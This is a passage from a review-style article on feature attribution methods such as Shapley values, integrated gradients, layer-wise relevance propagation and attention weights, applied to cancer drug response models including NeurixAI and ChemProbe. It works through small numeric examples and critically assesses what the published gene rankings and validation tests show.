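Shapley values avoid this. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to share the winnings of a cooperative game. For a prediction, one starts with every feature at its baseline value, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

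φᵢ = Σ over S of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

In this formula, S is any set of features that excludes feature i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S have their actual values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. In the max example, each feature gets 1/2, since whichever comes first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing.

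For f = x₁·x₂ at (2, 3) with baseline (1, 1), changing x₁ from 1 to 2 first raises the output from 1 to 2, and then changing x₂ from 1 to 3 raises it to 6, so x₁ contributes 1 and x₂ contributes 4. If x₂ changes first, it contributes 2 and x₁ contributes 3. The averages over the two orders are 2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂, the same as with integrated gradients.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values give different scores for f = x₁²·x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, the gradient for x₁ is 2α² and the gradient for x₂ is α², so their integrated gradients scores are the averages, 2/3 and 1/3. In the Shapley calculation, the output stays at 0 until both features are set to 1, so whichever feature is set second is credited with the full increase of 1. Averaged over the two orders, each feature scores 1/2. The scores differ because the Shapley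 calculation uses only feature values of 0 and 1, which squaring leaves unchanged, while integrated gradients also uses the values in between.

Sundararajan and colleagues give another example, f = min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). This could represent a drug whose effect depends on the scarcer of two proteins, one that carries it into the cell and one that it attacks. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the scarcer protein, x₁, while Shapley values give each protein half. Either result is defensible, because the scarcer protein limits the effect but the drug needs both. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result "somewhat subjective".

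Exact Shapley values require a prediction for every subset of features. With 19,000 genes, the number of subsets has 5,720 digits. Adding the genes one at a time in just a single order takes 19,000 runs of the model. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) therefore introduced SHAP, a family of approximations. Kernel SHAP switches random subsets of features on and off and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions, weighted so that the coefficients approach the Shapley values. It works with any model, but fitting the linear model by ordinary regression requires at least as many subsets as there are genes. Deep SHAP passes contributions backward through a network's layers, which is much faster but less exact.

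For random forests and similar models, a later method called TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values in manageable time. This is useful because the best model for new cell lines in the DrEval comparison was a random forest. The output of a random forest changes in jumps, so it has no usable gradient and integrated gradients can't explain it.

SHAP also requires a decision about what it means for a gene to be absent, since the model needs a value for every gene. One option is to take values from other samples, regardless of the levels of the genes that are present. Because many genes rise and fall together, this can create profiles that no cell would have. Using only values that fit the genes that are present keeps the profiles realistic, but a gene that the model ignores can then receive credit because its level reveals that of a gene the model does use. The two options agree only if the genes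 vary independently. Lundberg and Lee prove that, once "absent" has been defined, only Shapley values satisfy completeness and two other reasonable properties among methods that treat each feature as either present or absent.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, worked backward through the network's own connections. In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the output unit starts with a relevance equal to the prediction. Each unit then passes its relevance to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them supplied:

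Rᵢ = Σₖ Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to unit k in the next layer. The total score stays the same from layer to layer, so the input scores add up to the prediction. The procedure takes one forward and one backward pass.

An invented network with two genes shows the steps. Gene 1 has the value 2 and gene 2 has the value 1. Two hidden units combine them, and each gives zero if its sum is negative:

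h₁ = x₁ + x₂ = 3

h₂ = 2x₁ − x₂ = 3

prediction = 2h₁ − h₂ = 3

The hidden units h₁ and h₂ contribute 6 and −3 to the prediction, so those are their relevances. Gene 1 contributed two thirds of h₁ and gene 2 one third, so h₁ passes back 4 to gene 1 and 2 to gene 2. Gene 1 contributed 4 to h₂ and gene 2 contributed −1, so h₂ passes back −4 to gene 1 and +1 to gene 2. Gene 1's total relevance is 4 − 4 = 0, and gene 2's is 2 + 1 = 3.

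Bach and colleagues define LRP by constraints that many rules satisfy. The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because it then divides by a number close to zero. A common alternative, the gamma rule, multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ before sharing out the relevance, which gives positive contributions more influence on the result. The table compares the methods on the small network, with (0, 0) as the baseline where a method needs one.

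| Method | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Work for one explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 3 | One backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 3 | Usually 20 to 300 backward passes |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 2.5 | Every subset of genes, or a large sample |
| LRP, basic rule | 0 | 3 | One backward pass |
| LRP, gamma rule with γ = 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | One backward pass |

Every row adds up to 3, though gradient times input does so only because the network has no constant terms. Gene 1 scores zero in three rows because its effects through the two hidden units cancel as both genes rise together from the baseline. But if gene 1 alone dropped to zero, h₂ would switch off and the prediction would fall from 3 to 2. The Shapley calculation includes that comparison, so gene 1 gets some credit. The scores in the last row don't correspond to any particular change in the input. They depend on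 γ, and with γ = 0.25 they would be about 0.8 and 2.2.

Two methods can disagree about a gene without either being wrong, because they may be measuring the effects of different changes to the input. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that such disagreement is informative about the model only if the methods share a baseline and their other assumptions.

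Sundararajan and colleagues have a more basic objection to LRP. They show that it can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to know which genes the predictions depend on, because retraining can produce different wiring with the same behaviour, although it may be tolerable for someone studying how one particular network is wired.

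LRP has practical advantages in drug response models. In *Neural interaction explainable AI predicts drug response across cancers*, Keyl, Keyl and colleagues (2025) used LRP's gamma rule on NeurixAI, a model they trained on 476 cell lines and 1,135 drugs. The model reduces the expression profile and the drug to 1,000 numbers each, multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the products to get the prediction. Keyl and colleagues could therefore trace a tumour's 1,000 numbers back to its genes once, then use a simple matrix multiplication to combine the results for any drug.

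### Attention weights

Some drug response models contain attention layers, whose weights look like ready-made scores. An attention layer takes a weighted average of its inputs:

z = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + …

The weights α are never negative and add up to 1, and the network recalculates them for each sample. A large weight on a gene does not necessarily mean that the gene made a large contribution to the prediction.

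A gene's attention weight is only one factor in its contribution to the output, which is the weight multiplied by h. Suppose gene A has a weight of 0.8 and an h of 0.1, while gene B has a weight of 0.2 and an h of 2. Gene A then adds 0.08 to the output and gene B adds 0.4, so gene B contributes five times as much with a quarter of the weight. Because the weights are never negative, they don't show whether a gene favours sensitivity or resistance. In a deeper network, the h for gene A may already contain information from other genes. Sundararajan and colleagues also note that an input can influence the output through routes that bypass the attention layer.

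Different attention weights can also give the same prediction. If h were 1 for both genes, any pair of weights would give the same output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that they could often replace a trained text classifier's attention weights with very different ones and get almost the same prediction. The original weights correlated poorly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out single words.

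Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one wrong, and proposed tests for when attention weights are informative. This is a fair reply to the claim that attention never explains anything, but the weights still don't measure how much each input contributed to a prediction. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues on practical grounds that researchers who want contributions should use methods designed to measure them. The debate mostly concerned small text classifiers, so it can't show how often attention misleads in drug response models, but attention uses the same arithmetic in both.

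### Learned graph masks

GNNExplainer, which *GNNExplainer* (2019) introduced, explains graph neural networks, including those that take a drug as a graph of atoms and bonds. It attaches a number between 0 and 1 to each bond and each atom property, and multiplies the network's inputs by these numbers. It then adjusts this mask, leaving the trained network as it is, until a small part of the graph gives nearly the same prediction as the whole. Formally, it looks for the subgraph G_S that maximises the mutual information with the prediction Y:

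MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G_S)

H stands for uncertainty. The first term is fixed for a trained network, so the method searches for the subgraph that leaves the least uncertainty about the prediction. This formula suits a model that outputs class probabilities, but a model that outputs a single IC50 needs another measure of agreement, such as squared error.

The mask therefore identifies a part of the molecule that is enough to reproduce the prediction. Its values have no sign and don't add up to any particular quantity. *Explainable artificial intelligence reveals divergent learning* contrasts this with EdgeSHAPer, which estimates a Shapley value for each bond and so separates bonds that raise the prediction from bonds that lower it. GNNExplainer also needs a new optimisation for every prediction and an arbitrary cut-off to turn the mask into a subgraph, as *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*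 points out. *Knowledge Graphs for drug repurposing* adds that repeated runs on the same case can give different masks. This could happen, for example, if either of two groups of atoms is sufficient by itself. The mask can then keep one group and drop the other, whereas Shapley values would divide the credit between them.

### What to compare a tumour with

For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture as the baseline because it contains no objects and the network gives it a score near zero. Gene expression has no equally obvious baseline. A profile of zeros would describe a sample that makes no RNA from any gene, unlike any living cell. The model has never trained on anything similar, so its prediction for that profile is unreliable, yet the attribution scores must add up to the difference between the real sample's prediction and this one.

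In practice, however, zero often represents the average sample, because many developers first standardise the data by subtracting each gene's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Keyl and colleagues did this for NeurixAI. Bontonou, Haget and colleagues (2023) also did it in *Studying Limits of Explainability by Integrated Gradients for Gene Expression Models*, where they preferred integrated gradients to SHAP because it was faster. If a paper reports only a "zero baseline", readers must work out whether it compared the tumour with an average sample or with one that has no gene expression.

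An average sample is a clearer baseline, because the scores then explain why the model predicts a different response for this tumour than for a typical one. The scores still depend on which samples are averaged. A lung tumour differs from the average of all cancers partly in genes that are typical of lung, and those genes can receive large scores. Compared with the average lung tumour, the same genes would be close to the baseline and score near zero. A doctor choosing a drug for a patient with lung cancer already knows where the tumour arose, so the comparison with other lung tumours is usually more relevant.

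Another option is to use normal tissue as the baseline. In *Identifying common transcriptome signatures of cancer by interpreting deep learning models*, Jha, Quesnel-Vallières and colleagues (2022) trained a network to distinguish tumours from normal tissue and used the median of the normal samples. This suits their question of what makes a sample look cancerous, but works less well for a drug response model trained only on cancer cell lines, because its prediction for normal tissue would again be a guess.

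Jha and colleagues also found that a gene with a high positive score was not necessarily more active in tumours than in normal tissue. This can happen because integrated gradients multiplies a gene's difference from its baseline by the average gradient of the model's output. If the gene is below its baseline and the output falls as the gene's expression rises, both numbers are negative and the score is positive. A score of −1.5 for a drug's IC50 could therefore come from a gene expressed above or below its baseline, so readers also need the expression value.

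Instead of one baseline, a researcher can use many real samples and average the scores. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) derives the corresponding form of completeness, in which the averaged scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction for the baseline samples. That average generally differs from the prediction for the average sample. For example, if f = x₁·x₂ and the baseline samples are (0, 0) and (2, 2), the average prediction is 2, but the prediction for the average sample, (1, 1), is 1. Using real samples avoids starting from an average of leukaemias and carcinomas that resembles neither, although the points on the line between each baseline and the sample being explained may still be unlike any cell.

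Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a prediction near zero, so that the scores seem to divide up the prediction itself. But in drug response models that predict ln IC50, zero has no special meaning. It corresponds to 1 micromolar only because the laboratory reports its doses in micromolar. The scores therefore only make sense as shares of the difference between the prediction and the prediction for a stated baseline. The baseline must also contain the same drug as the input if the scores are to explain why one tumour responds differently from another. If the baseline sets the drug's description to zeros, much of the total may go to the drug, because differences in average potency between drugs account for most of the variation in IC50.

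The choice of baseline can have large effects. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which a zero baseline and an average baseline could give attributions of opposite sign for most features of the same input. They don't consider this a fault in the method, as long as researchers state their baseline and don't present the result as the only correct one.

### One tumour or many

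All the scores so far are local, meaning that each explains one prediction for one sample. Papers more often report global scores, which summarise local scores over many samples, and the method of summarising can change which genes rank highest. Suppose gene A scores −1 in half the tumours and +1 in the other half, while gene B scores −0.3 in all of them. The plain averages are 0 and −0.3, so gene B ranks first. Ignoring the signs gives averages of 1 and 0.3, so gene A ranks first. Gene A is much more useful for deciding which patients should get the drug, but a list based on plain averages would omit it.

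The choice of samples to average over also affects which genes rank highest. Bontonou and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise 33 cancer types from expression profiles, then ranked genes by average score, once within each type and once over all the samples together. A classifier given only the top genes worked better when those genes came from the within-type rankings. Something similar probably applies to drugs, because averaging over a whole screen would favour genes linked to general drug sensitivity over genes that matter for only one class of drug.

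Some global scores divide a model's accuracy, rather than its predictions, among its features. Sarpong and Commey describe one such score, SAGE, which uses Shapley values. A gene that strongly moves the predictions in the wrong direction would have large local scores but a poor SAGE value.

### Contribution and cause

An attribution describes the model, including its faults. Sundararajan and colleagues examined a network that predicts whether molecules are active against a target, and found that several atoms in one molecule had identical attribution scores despite having different neighbours. They traced this to the network's design, which did not fully combine information about atoms and their neighbours. The scores were useful because they reflected what the network did, even though that behaviour made little chemical sense.

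For the same reason, a high score doesn't show that a gene causes the response. Keyl and colleagues say that the associations NeurixAI finds do not imply causation, and Jha and colleagues note that their high-scoring genes could reflect causes of cancer, its consequences, or both.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values change the number that represents a gene in the model's input and record how the model's output changes. This can look like an experiment, but the method sets the other 19,000 or so numbers, so they don't respond to the change. In a living cell, switching off one gene changes the activity of others, and the cell may compensate or die. Observing these effects takes an experiment on cells, such as the gene knockout by Corsello and colleagues.

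## Which genes drive the predictions

Keyl and colleagues used attribution to calculate gene scores for their model NeurixAI. Scoring 19,193 genes for every pair of the 476 cell lines and 1,135 drugs in its PRISM training data would give about 10 billion scores, so the researchers looked closely at 12 drugs that the model predicted well.

### How NeurixAI makes a prediction

NeurixAI combines the 1,000 numbers from its tumour network (t) with the 1,000 from its drug network (d) in an inner product:

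prediction = t₁d₁ + t₂d₂ + … + t₁₀₀₀d₁₀₀₀

Relevance propagation divides only the t values among the genes, so a gene's score for a particular drug is

φᵢ = d₁ × (gene i's part of t₁) + … + d₁₀₀₀ × (gene i's part of t₁₀₀₀)

If two drugs have similar d values, every gene will have similar scores for both. Keyl and colleagues found that drugs of the same class had similar gene scores, which the design makes likely whenever the drug network has learned to treat those drugs alike.

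The drug's description combines an identity label, a fingerprint and 500 numbers derived from a map that links drugs to their known targets and pathways. These numbers are similar for drugs with the same targets, but they don't include the targets' names, so renaming every target on the map wouldn't change them. The model therefore receives similar numbers for lapatinib and poziotinib, which act on similar proteins, but it has to learn from the screen that expression of the gene ERBB2 matters for both. If the description had included the name ERBB2, finding that gene at the top of the list would be much weaker evidence that the model had learned this from the screening data.

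### How well it predicts

Before training, Keyl and colleagues standardised the responses to each drug (the logarithm of the area under the curve) to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This removes the differences in average response between drugs, which inflate many published correlations, but a cell line's general sensitivity remains. They tested the model only on cell lines it had not trained on.

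Under these stricter conditions, the model's mean squared error was 0.92. Predicting the average response every time would give an error of about 1, so NeurixAI explains roughly 8% of the variance. The researchers also fitted simpler models separately to each drug, using default or fixed settings, and these had errors between 0.93 and 1.2. The best came within 0.01 of NeurixAI, so the comparison gives little reason to prefer a tumour network with about 200 million weights.

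Keyl and colleagues put more emphasis on Spearman's rho, the correlation between the predicted and measured rankings of the cell lines. They say the model "captures" a drug if rho exceeds 0.2, a threshold they took from earlier work. NeurixAI captured 526 of the 1,135 drugs, or 46%. With about 95 test lines, an uninformative model would pass the threshold for only about 3% of drugs. But the threshold is low, because a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to 4% of the variance in the ranks. On Sanger data for cell lines outside the training set, the model captured 51% of drugs.

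The model predicted responses to some drugs much more accurately. The median rho was 0.48 for MEK inhibitors and 0.40 for EGFR inhibitors, and the highest for any single drug was 0.64, for the EGFR inhibitor poziotinib. The model captured 60% of targeted drugs and 60% of chemotherapies, but only 30% of drugs for conditions other than cancer. The 12 drugs with detailed gene results are among those it predicted best. For a typical drug in the screen, an explanation would describe a prediction that contains little information about the response.

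### Targets and resistance genes

Keyl and colleagues measured a gene's importance for a drug by averaging its absolute scores over all the cell lines, and then ranked the genes. A gene with a percentile rank of 99 scored higher than 99% of the others. The table shows the main kinds of result.

| Gene | Drugs | Percentile rank | High expression favours | Relation to the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
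| MDM2 | Idasanutlin | 99.99 | Sensitivity | Target |
| ERBB2 | Five EGFR inhibitors | Above 99.7 | Sensitivity | Target, or close relative of it |
| EGFR | The same five | 95.2 for lapatinib, above 98.2 for the rest | Sensitivity | Target |
| ABCB1 | Vincristine, vinblastine | Among the top genes | Resistance | Pumps the drug out of the cell |
| MAP2K1 | MEK inhibitors | Below 20 | – | Target |
| ODF3L1, CCDC188 | MEK inhibitors | Among the top genes | Sensitivity | None known |

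With 19,193 genes, a gene can have a high percentile rank and still have hundreds of others above it. MDM2 ranked in roughly the top two, but about 930 genes scored higher than EGFR for lapatinib. The contrast between drugs is more convincing. ERBB2 doesn't score highly for every drug, as it was below the 10th percentile for vincristine, vinblastine and idasanutlin.

ERBB2 also had opposite effects on the response to different drugs. High expression favoured sensitivity to EGFR inhibitors but resistance to the MEK inhibitors trametinib and cobimetinib. Genes like this therefore contribute to the differential response.

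Idasanutlin shows the clearest match between a drug's target and the model's prediction, but the match has two possible explanations. The drug blocks MDM2, a protein that marks p53 for destruction. This frees p53 to stop damaged cells from dividing, so the drug only helps if the tumour still has working p53. Working p53 also switches on the MDM2 gene, along with CDKN1A, SESN1, ZMAT3 and EDA2R, the other genes the model relied on most. MDM2 may therefore rank highly because it is a sign of working p53, and not because having more of the target makes cells more sensitive. Both explanations fit the drug's known mechanism, but they would lead to different follow-up experiments.

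ABCB1, which none of these drugs target, codes for a pump that removes many chemotherapy drugs from cells. Other researchers had linked it to resistance long before. Among the 12 drugs, NeurixAI associated it with resistance only for vincristine and vinblastine, most strongly in cancers of the liver, kidney and large intestine. When Keyl and colleagues examined all the drugs that the model captured, predicted resistance rose more steeply with ABCB1 expression for chemotherapies (a median slope of 0.39) than for targeted drugs (0.11) or non-cancer drugs (0.14). The pump is not mentioned in any drug's description, so the model must have learned this pattern from the responses.

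### A target near the bottom of the list

MEK inhibitors block the proteins MEK1 and MEK2, and the gene for MEK1 is MAP2K1. NeurixAI predicts sensitivity to these drugs better than to almost any others, yet MAP2K1 ranked below the 20th percentile of genes for influence on those predictions. MAP2K6 and MAP3K21, which code for related signalling proteins, ranked above the 98th.

This isn't necessarily a mistake. An attribution method scores a gene by how differences in its expression affect the prediction, so MEK1 will tend to score low if nearly every cell line makes a similar amount of it. Sensitivity depends more on whether the cell needs the growth signal that passes through MEK. A BRAF mutation can make a cell depend on that signal without changing the amount of MEK1.

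Genes that respond to the signal are better indicators. *Systematic identification of pan-cancer single-gene expression biomarkers in drug high-throughput screens* (Kutkaite, Avar and colleagues, 2026) fitted linear models to 385 drugs from GDSC. For drugs that act on this signal chain, SPRY4 repeatedly ranked near the top. It codes for a protein that restrains the chain, and the paper suggests that its expression shows how active the chain is. *Drug response profile-based machine learning enables strategic cell line and compound selection* (Abdel-Rehim, Tate and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result for refametinib, another MEK inhibitor. Expression of ETV5 and SPRY2, which help to regulate the same signals, predicted response, but expression of the MEK genes did not.

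A drug's target probably often ranks low among the genes that drive predictions. Parca, Pepe and colleagues (*Modeling cancer drug response through drug-specific informative genes*, 2019) compared target expression with IC50 for 178 drugs in 961 cell lines and found no general correlation. They then predicted response from the genes whose proteins physically interact with the target. The correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.22 with these genes, which averaged 23 per drug, and 0.36 when they followed the interactions three steps out, to 745 genes. Random gene sets of the same size did about as well, and using all the genes gave 0.42.

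Other results are somewhat more favourable to targets. According to *New insight for pharmacogenomics studies from the transcriptional analysis of two large-scale cancer cell line panels* (2017), Rees and colleagues found that target expression and sensitivity were correlated in 31% of cases. In *Feature selection strategies for drug sensitivity prediction*, Koras, Juraeva and colleagues (2020) predicted response to 23 drugs better with inputs chosen from known targets and pathways than with inputs an algorithm selected from the data. Parca and colleagues found that the genes in a target's pathways gave better predictions than the full set of genes for 20 of their 178 drugs. Target expression seems to be informative for a minority of drugs, and for the rest a faithful explanation should rank the target low.

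### Neighbours on a chromosome

ERBB2 ranks high, as one would hope, but its rank is harder to interpret. When Keyl and colleagues grouped genes by how their scores varied across cell lines, ERBB2 fell into a group with MIEN1 and PGAP3, and often STARD3. These genes are neighbours on chromosome 17. Some tumours carry many extra copies of this stretch of DNA (an amplification), which raises the expression of all the genes on it together. With only expression data, a model will have great difficulty identifying which of them makes a tumour sensitive.

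A simplified example shows what happens to the scores. Suppose that only ERBB2 affects the response to a drug, and that each unit of its standardised expression lowers the response measure by 2. If the four genes always have the same standardised expression, these two linear models make identical predictions for every tumour:

model 1 = −2 × ERBB2

model 2 = −0.5 × ERBB2 − 0.5 × MIEN1 − 0.5 × PGAP3 − 0.5 × STARD3

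For a tumour with all four genes 3 units above average, model 1 gives ERBB2 a score of −6 and the others zero, while model 2 gives each gene −1.5. Each set of scores correctly describes its model. Many training procedures favour model 2 because they penalise the sum of the squared weights, which is 4 for model 1 and 1 for model 2. NeurixAI's training included a mild penalty of this kind.

So a neighbouring gene with no effect on drug response can score as highly as ERBB2. A better attribution method would not help, because the fault is in the data. To distinguish the genes' effects, researchers could include tumours in which the genes vary separately, for example because the extra DNA contains only some of them, or switch off one gene at a time in living cells.

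A laboratory that only wants to predict who will respond could measure any of the four genes, as long as they keep rising together in new patients, whereas someone looking for a new drug target needs to know which gene the tumour depends on. Researchers could pick ERBB2 out of this group because they already knew it was a drug target, but they could not do that with an unfamiliar group of neighbouring genes.

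### Tissue markers and unexplained genes

Genes can also vary together because of the tissue a sample came from. For the leukaemia drug dasatinib, Keyl and colleagues found that four genes, BCO1, HNF1B, HAVCR1 and PDZK1IP1, favoured sensitivity mainly in kidney tumours, where the average score was −1.75, compared with −0.005 in other organs. HAVCR1 is better known as kidney injury molecule 1, and HNF1B helps to control kidney development. The model may simply have learned that kidney cancer lines tend to respond to dasatinib and used these genes to identify them.

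Kutkaite and colleagues measured how much tissue differences can influence a gene ranking. They trained linear models on ordinary expression data, then trained them again after standardising each gene within each cancer type, which removes the average differences between tissues. For the 266 drugs that the models could predict reasonably well, only 5.3% of the top-ten genes appeared both before and after the correction. The corrected models were also slightly better at ranking cell lines within a cancer type. SPRY4 entered the top ten only after the correction, as did ERBB2 for drugs acting on EGFR signalling. NeurixAI ranked ERBB2 highly without such a correction, so tissue differences don't always hide a target.

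ODF3L1 and CCDC188 were among the most important genes for MEK inhibitors, although biologists mainly associate them with sperm production. Keyl and colleagues conclude that one must assume the genes play no mechanistic role, but they also cite papers linking ODF3L1 to patients' prognosis and CCDC188 to a growth-signal pathway and to chemotherapy response. So much has been published about cancer that a determined reader can find a supporting paper for almost any gene, so a plausible story is weak evidence that a high-scoring gene matters.

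The same caution applies to differences between related drugs. TMCC2 was at the 92nd percentile for lapatinib but the 27th for pelitinib, another EGFR inhibitor. This gap could be due to chance, since some of the 19,193 genes will differ widely by chance, and about 1,500 genes scored higher than TMCC2 even for lapatinib. Keyl and colleagues also retrained NeurixAI without the information about shared targets. Scores from the two versions correlated at 0.80 for the top 0.1% of genes but only 0.56 overall. The top 20 or so genes are therefore a safer basis for interpretation than lower-ranked ones.

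### ChemProbe and the choice of dose

ChemProbe, the model by Connell and colleagues, predicts the survival of a cell line at one dose instead of a summary of the whole curve. The researchers trained it on CTRP data, which gave them about 5.8 million examples when they counted every dose separately. The compound and its dose determine how the network adjusts its internal description of the cell line. Each number h in that description becomes

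γh + β

where the network calculates γ and β from the compound's fingerprint and the dose. This outperformed simply joining the two descriptions, with an R² of about 0.71 instead of 0.61 on unseen cell lines. Much of that R² must come from differences between doses and between compounds, so it says little about how well the model tells patients apart.

The gene scores depend on the dose because survival does. At a very low dose nearly every cell survives, so there is little difference in survival to attribute to genes. Connell and colleagues therefore used ChemProbe to predict survival at 32 doses, fitted a curve to find the IC50, and calculated integrated gradients at that dose. This compares cell lines at the same predicted effect, about half survival, even if one needs a hundred times more of the drug to reach it.

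Their baseline was less well chosen, because it set the compound's description to zero as well as the gene values. The scores therefore don't purely compare a cell line with an average line given the same drug. The raw scores also looked much like those from an untrained network, and the researchers had to standardise them within each cell line before using them.

After that adjustment, the scores did reflect the compounds' targets. Connell and colleagues clustered compounds from 28 groups, each with the same targets, using only their gene scores. These clusters matched the target groups better than clusters based on chemical structure did. In many groups, a gene for one of the targets scored higher than it did for other compounds.

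Two features of this analysis make it look stronger than it is. If a group of drugs had several targets, the researchers showed the one with the largest difference, so a group acting on five related proteins had five chances to show a large one. The scores also came from seven cell lines derived from only three parent lines, but the statistical tests treated every combination of compound and cell line as independent, so two compounds in seven lines counted as 14 samples.

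### Genes for a particular kind of cell death

ChemProbe's most specific biological result concerns ferroptosis, a form of cell death in which iron-dependent reactions damage the fats in cell membranes. Several compounds in the screen trigger it, including ML162 and RSL-3, which disable the protective enzyme GPX4. Connell and colleagues compared the gene scores for these compounds with the scores for all other compounds. Five genes that biologists already connect with ferroptosis (GPX4, SCD, SLC7A11, FSP1 and LRP8) were among the highest-scoring genes for the compounds that trigger it.

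To check whether the result only reflected differences in expression between cell lines, the researchers directly compared two breast cancer lines, MDA-MB-231 and HCC1806. GPX4 was the only one of these genes whose expression differed significantly, so the scores evidently reflected something that a simple comparison of expression would miss.

Connell and colleagues also tested ChemProbe on data from other researchers, who had knocked out the gene LRP8 in a breast cancer line. The knockout made the cells more vulnerable to ferroptosis, because LRP8 helps them take up the selenium they need to make GPX4. Given the expression profiles of the normal and altered cells, ChemProbe predicted that the altered cells would be more sensitive to four ferroptosis-inducing compounds. This is better evidence than a match with a list of known genes, because it comes from an experiment that changed the gene.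 But losing LRP8 also changed the expression of other genes, and the model may have responded to those instead.

### Testing the predictions in cells and patients

Connell and colleagues then tested new predictions in the laboratory. ChemProbe predicted that HCC1806 would be more sensitive than MDA-MB-231 to 201 of 228 compounds. The researchers tested six of the compounds with the largest predicted differences. Four were predicted to work better on HCC1806, and two, ML162 and RSL-3, were predicted to work better on MDA-MB-231. All six worked better on the predicted cell line, and the predicted and measured differences in IC50 correlated significantly (p = 0.035).

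Assuming that HCC1806 was generally the more sensitive line would have been enough to get the first four right. The other two are more impressive, but both compounds act on GPX4, so they count as little more than one successful prediction. Both cell lines have counterparts in the CCLE, which supplied the training profiles, so some of the models behind the prediction had probably trained on the same lines' responses. The test still shows that ChemProbe could work on cultures whose expression had drifted from the training data.

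The patient test used records from I-SPY2, a trial of drugs given before surgery for early breast cancer. A patient counted as a responder if surgeons found no remaining invasive cancer in the breast or nearby lymph nodes. ChemProbe's panel included five of the trial's drugs. The researchers used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well its predictions separated responders from non-responders. This area is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen responder as more sensitive than a randomly chosen non-responder, so guessing gives 0.5. The results averaged 0.65, ranging from 0.60 for paclitaxel and neratinib to 0.73 for veliparib.

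An average of 0.65 is modest but encouraging for a model trained only on cell lines, particularly since the trial measured expression with microarrays. However, most patients received paclitaxel together with other drugs, while ChemProbe predicted the effect of one drug at a time. The results for veliparib and carboplatin come from the same 71 patients, who received both. Response rates also differ between subtypes of breast cancer, so a model could score above 0.5 by recognising the subtype, without using any information about the drug.

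Connell and colleagues also report that ChemProbe classified patients significantly more accurately than the trial did. They counted the trial's decision to give a patient a drug as a prediction that the patient would respond, and since about 30% of patients responded, the trial's accuracy was about 30%. If ChemProbe's figures are shares of all patients, 21% were correctly predicted responders, 37% were false alarms and 9.5% were missed responders. That leaves about 33% correctly predicted non-responders, for an accuracy of about 54%. Predicting that nobody would respond would have been about 70% accurate. A fairer summary is that 36% of the patients ChemProbe picked as responders did respond, compared with 30% of all patients, and that it missed almost a third of responders.

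The laboratory and patient tests evaluated ChemProbe's predictions, not its explanations. A model can rank two cell lines correctly for reasons unrelated to its highest-scoring genes, and Connell and colleagues say that possible mechanisms found by attribution still need biological testing.

### What finding the target proves

People who don't build models can already get gene scores of this kind. *CellHit* (Carli, De Oliveira Rosa and colleagues, 2025) presents a website that accepts a tumour's expression profile, aligns it with cell line data and predicts the tumour's response to drugs from the GDSC and PRISM screens. The website displays SHAP-based gene importance next to the predictions. A user who sees a drug's target ranked high will naturally take it as a sign that the prediction is sound.

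When a drug's target ranks among the most influential genes, the strength of that evidence depends first on how easily it could happen by chance. A particular gene has a 1% chance of landing in the top 1% of a randomly ordered list, so a single target ranked that high is fairly good evidence of a real association. But researchers often also count genes related to the target. In the study by Parca and colleagues, the pathways of a drug's targets contained 737 genes on average, so 30 genes drawn at random from 19,193 would have about a 70% chance of including at least one of them. Finding a gene from the target's pathway among the top 30 is therefore close to meaningless unless the researchers report how often random lists do the same.

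NeurixAI's recovered targets come from 12 well-predicted drugs, so they can't show how often the model would recover a drug's target across the 526 drugs it captured, let alone the full screen.

When a gene ranks highly for the drugs that target it and low for other drugs, as ERBB2 does in NeurixAI, the model has very probably learned a real association from the screen. A model that had learned only tissue types or the general fragility of cell lines would be unlikely to show this pattern. The linear models by Kutkaite and colleagues also found ERBB2, so deep learning isn't required, and linear models have the advantage that their weights can be read directly.

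Finding a known drug target among a model's top genes is little evidence that the unfamiliar genes beside it matter. NeurixAI linked SYT16 and FAM25A, as well as ERBB2, to better responses to EGFR inhibitors, but the decades of experiments that made ERBB2 familiar did not involve the other two. Results from Parca and colleagues are a reason to be careful with such genes. They selected a few hundred informative genes for each drug, and removing the most useful one lowered the correlation between predicted and measured response by only 0.02 on average. The remaining genes contained nearly the same information, so an equally accurate model could have ranked a different gene first.

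Kutkaite and colleagues tested one of their high-ranking genes, SLFN11, in living cells. Earlier work had linked it to sensitivity to drugs that damage DNA. The team reduced its expression in melanoma cells, treated the cells with gemcitabine and report that the drug became less effective. Even this result is not entirely clear, because the reported EC50 fell from 4.09 to 1.46 nanomolar when expression was reduced, which on its own would mean that the drug became more potent. Either the drug's maximum effect also shrank, or the two values are swapped in the paper.

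## Testing whether a gene explanation is faithful and stable

A laboratory can test only a few genes in living cells, as Kutkaite and colleagues did with SLFN11. Researchers can first run checks that need only the model and its data. These checks concern three properties. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model computes. It is stable if it stays much the same when developers retrain the model or apply it to a similar sample, such as a second biopsy of the same tumour. It is plausible if it agrees with what biologists already know.

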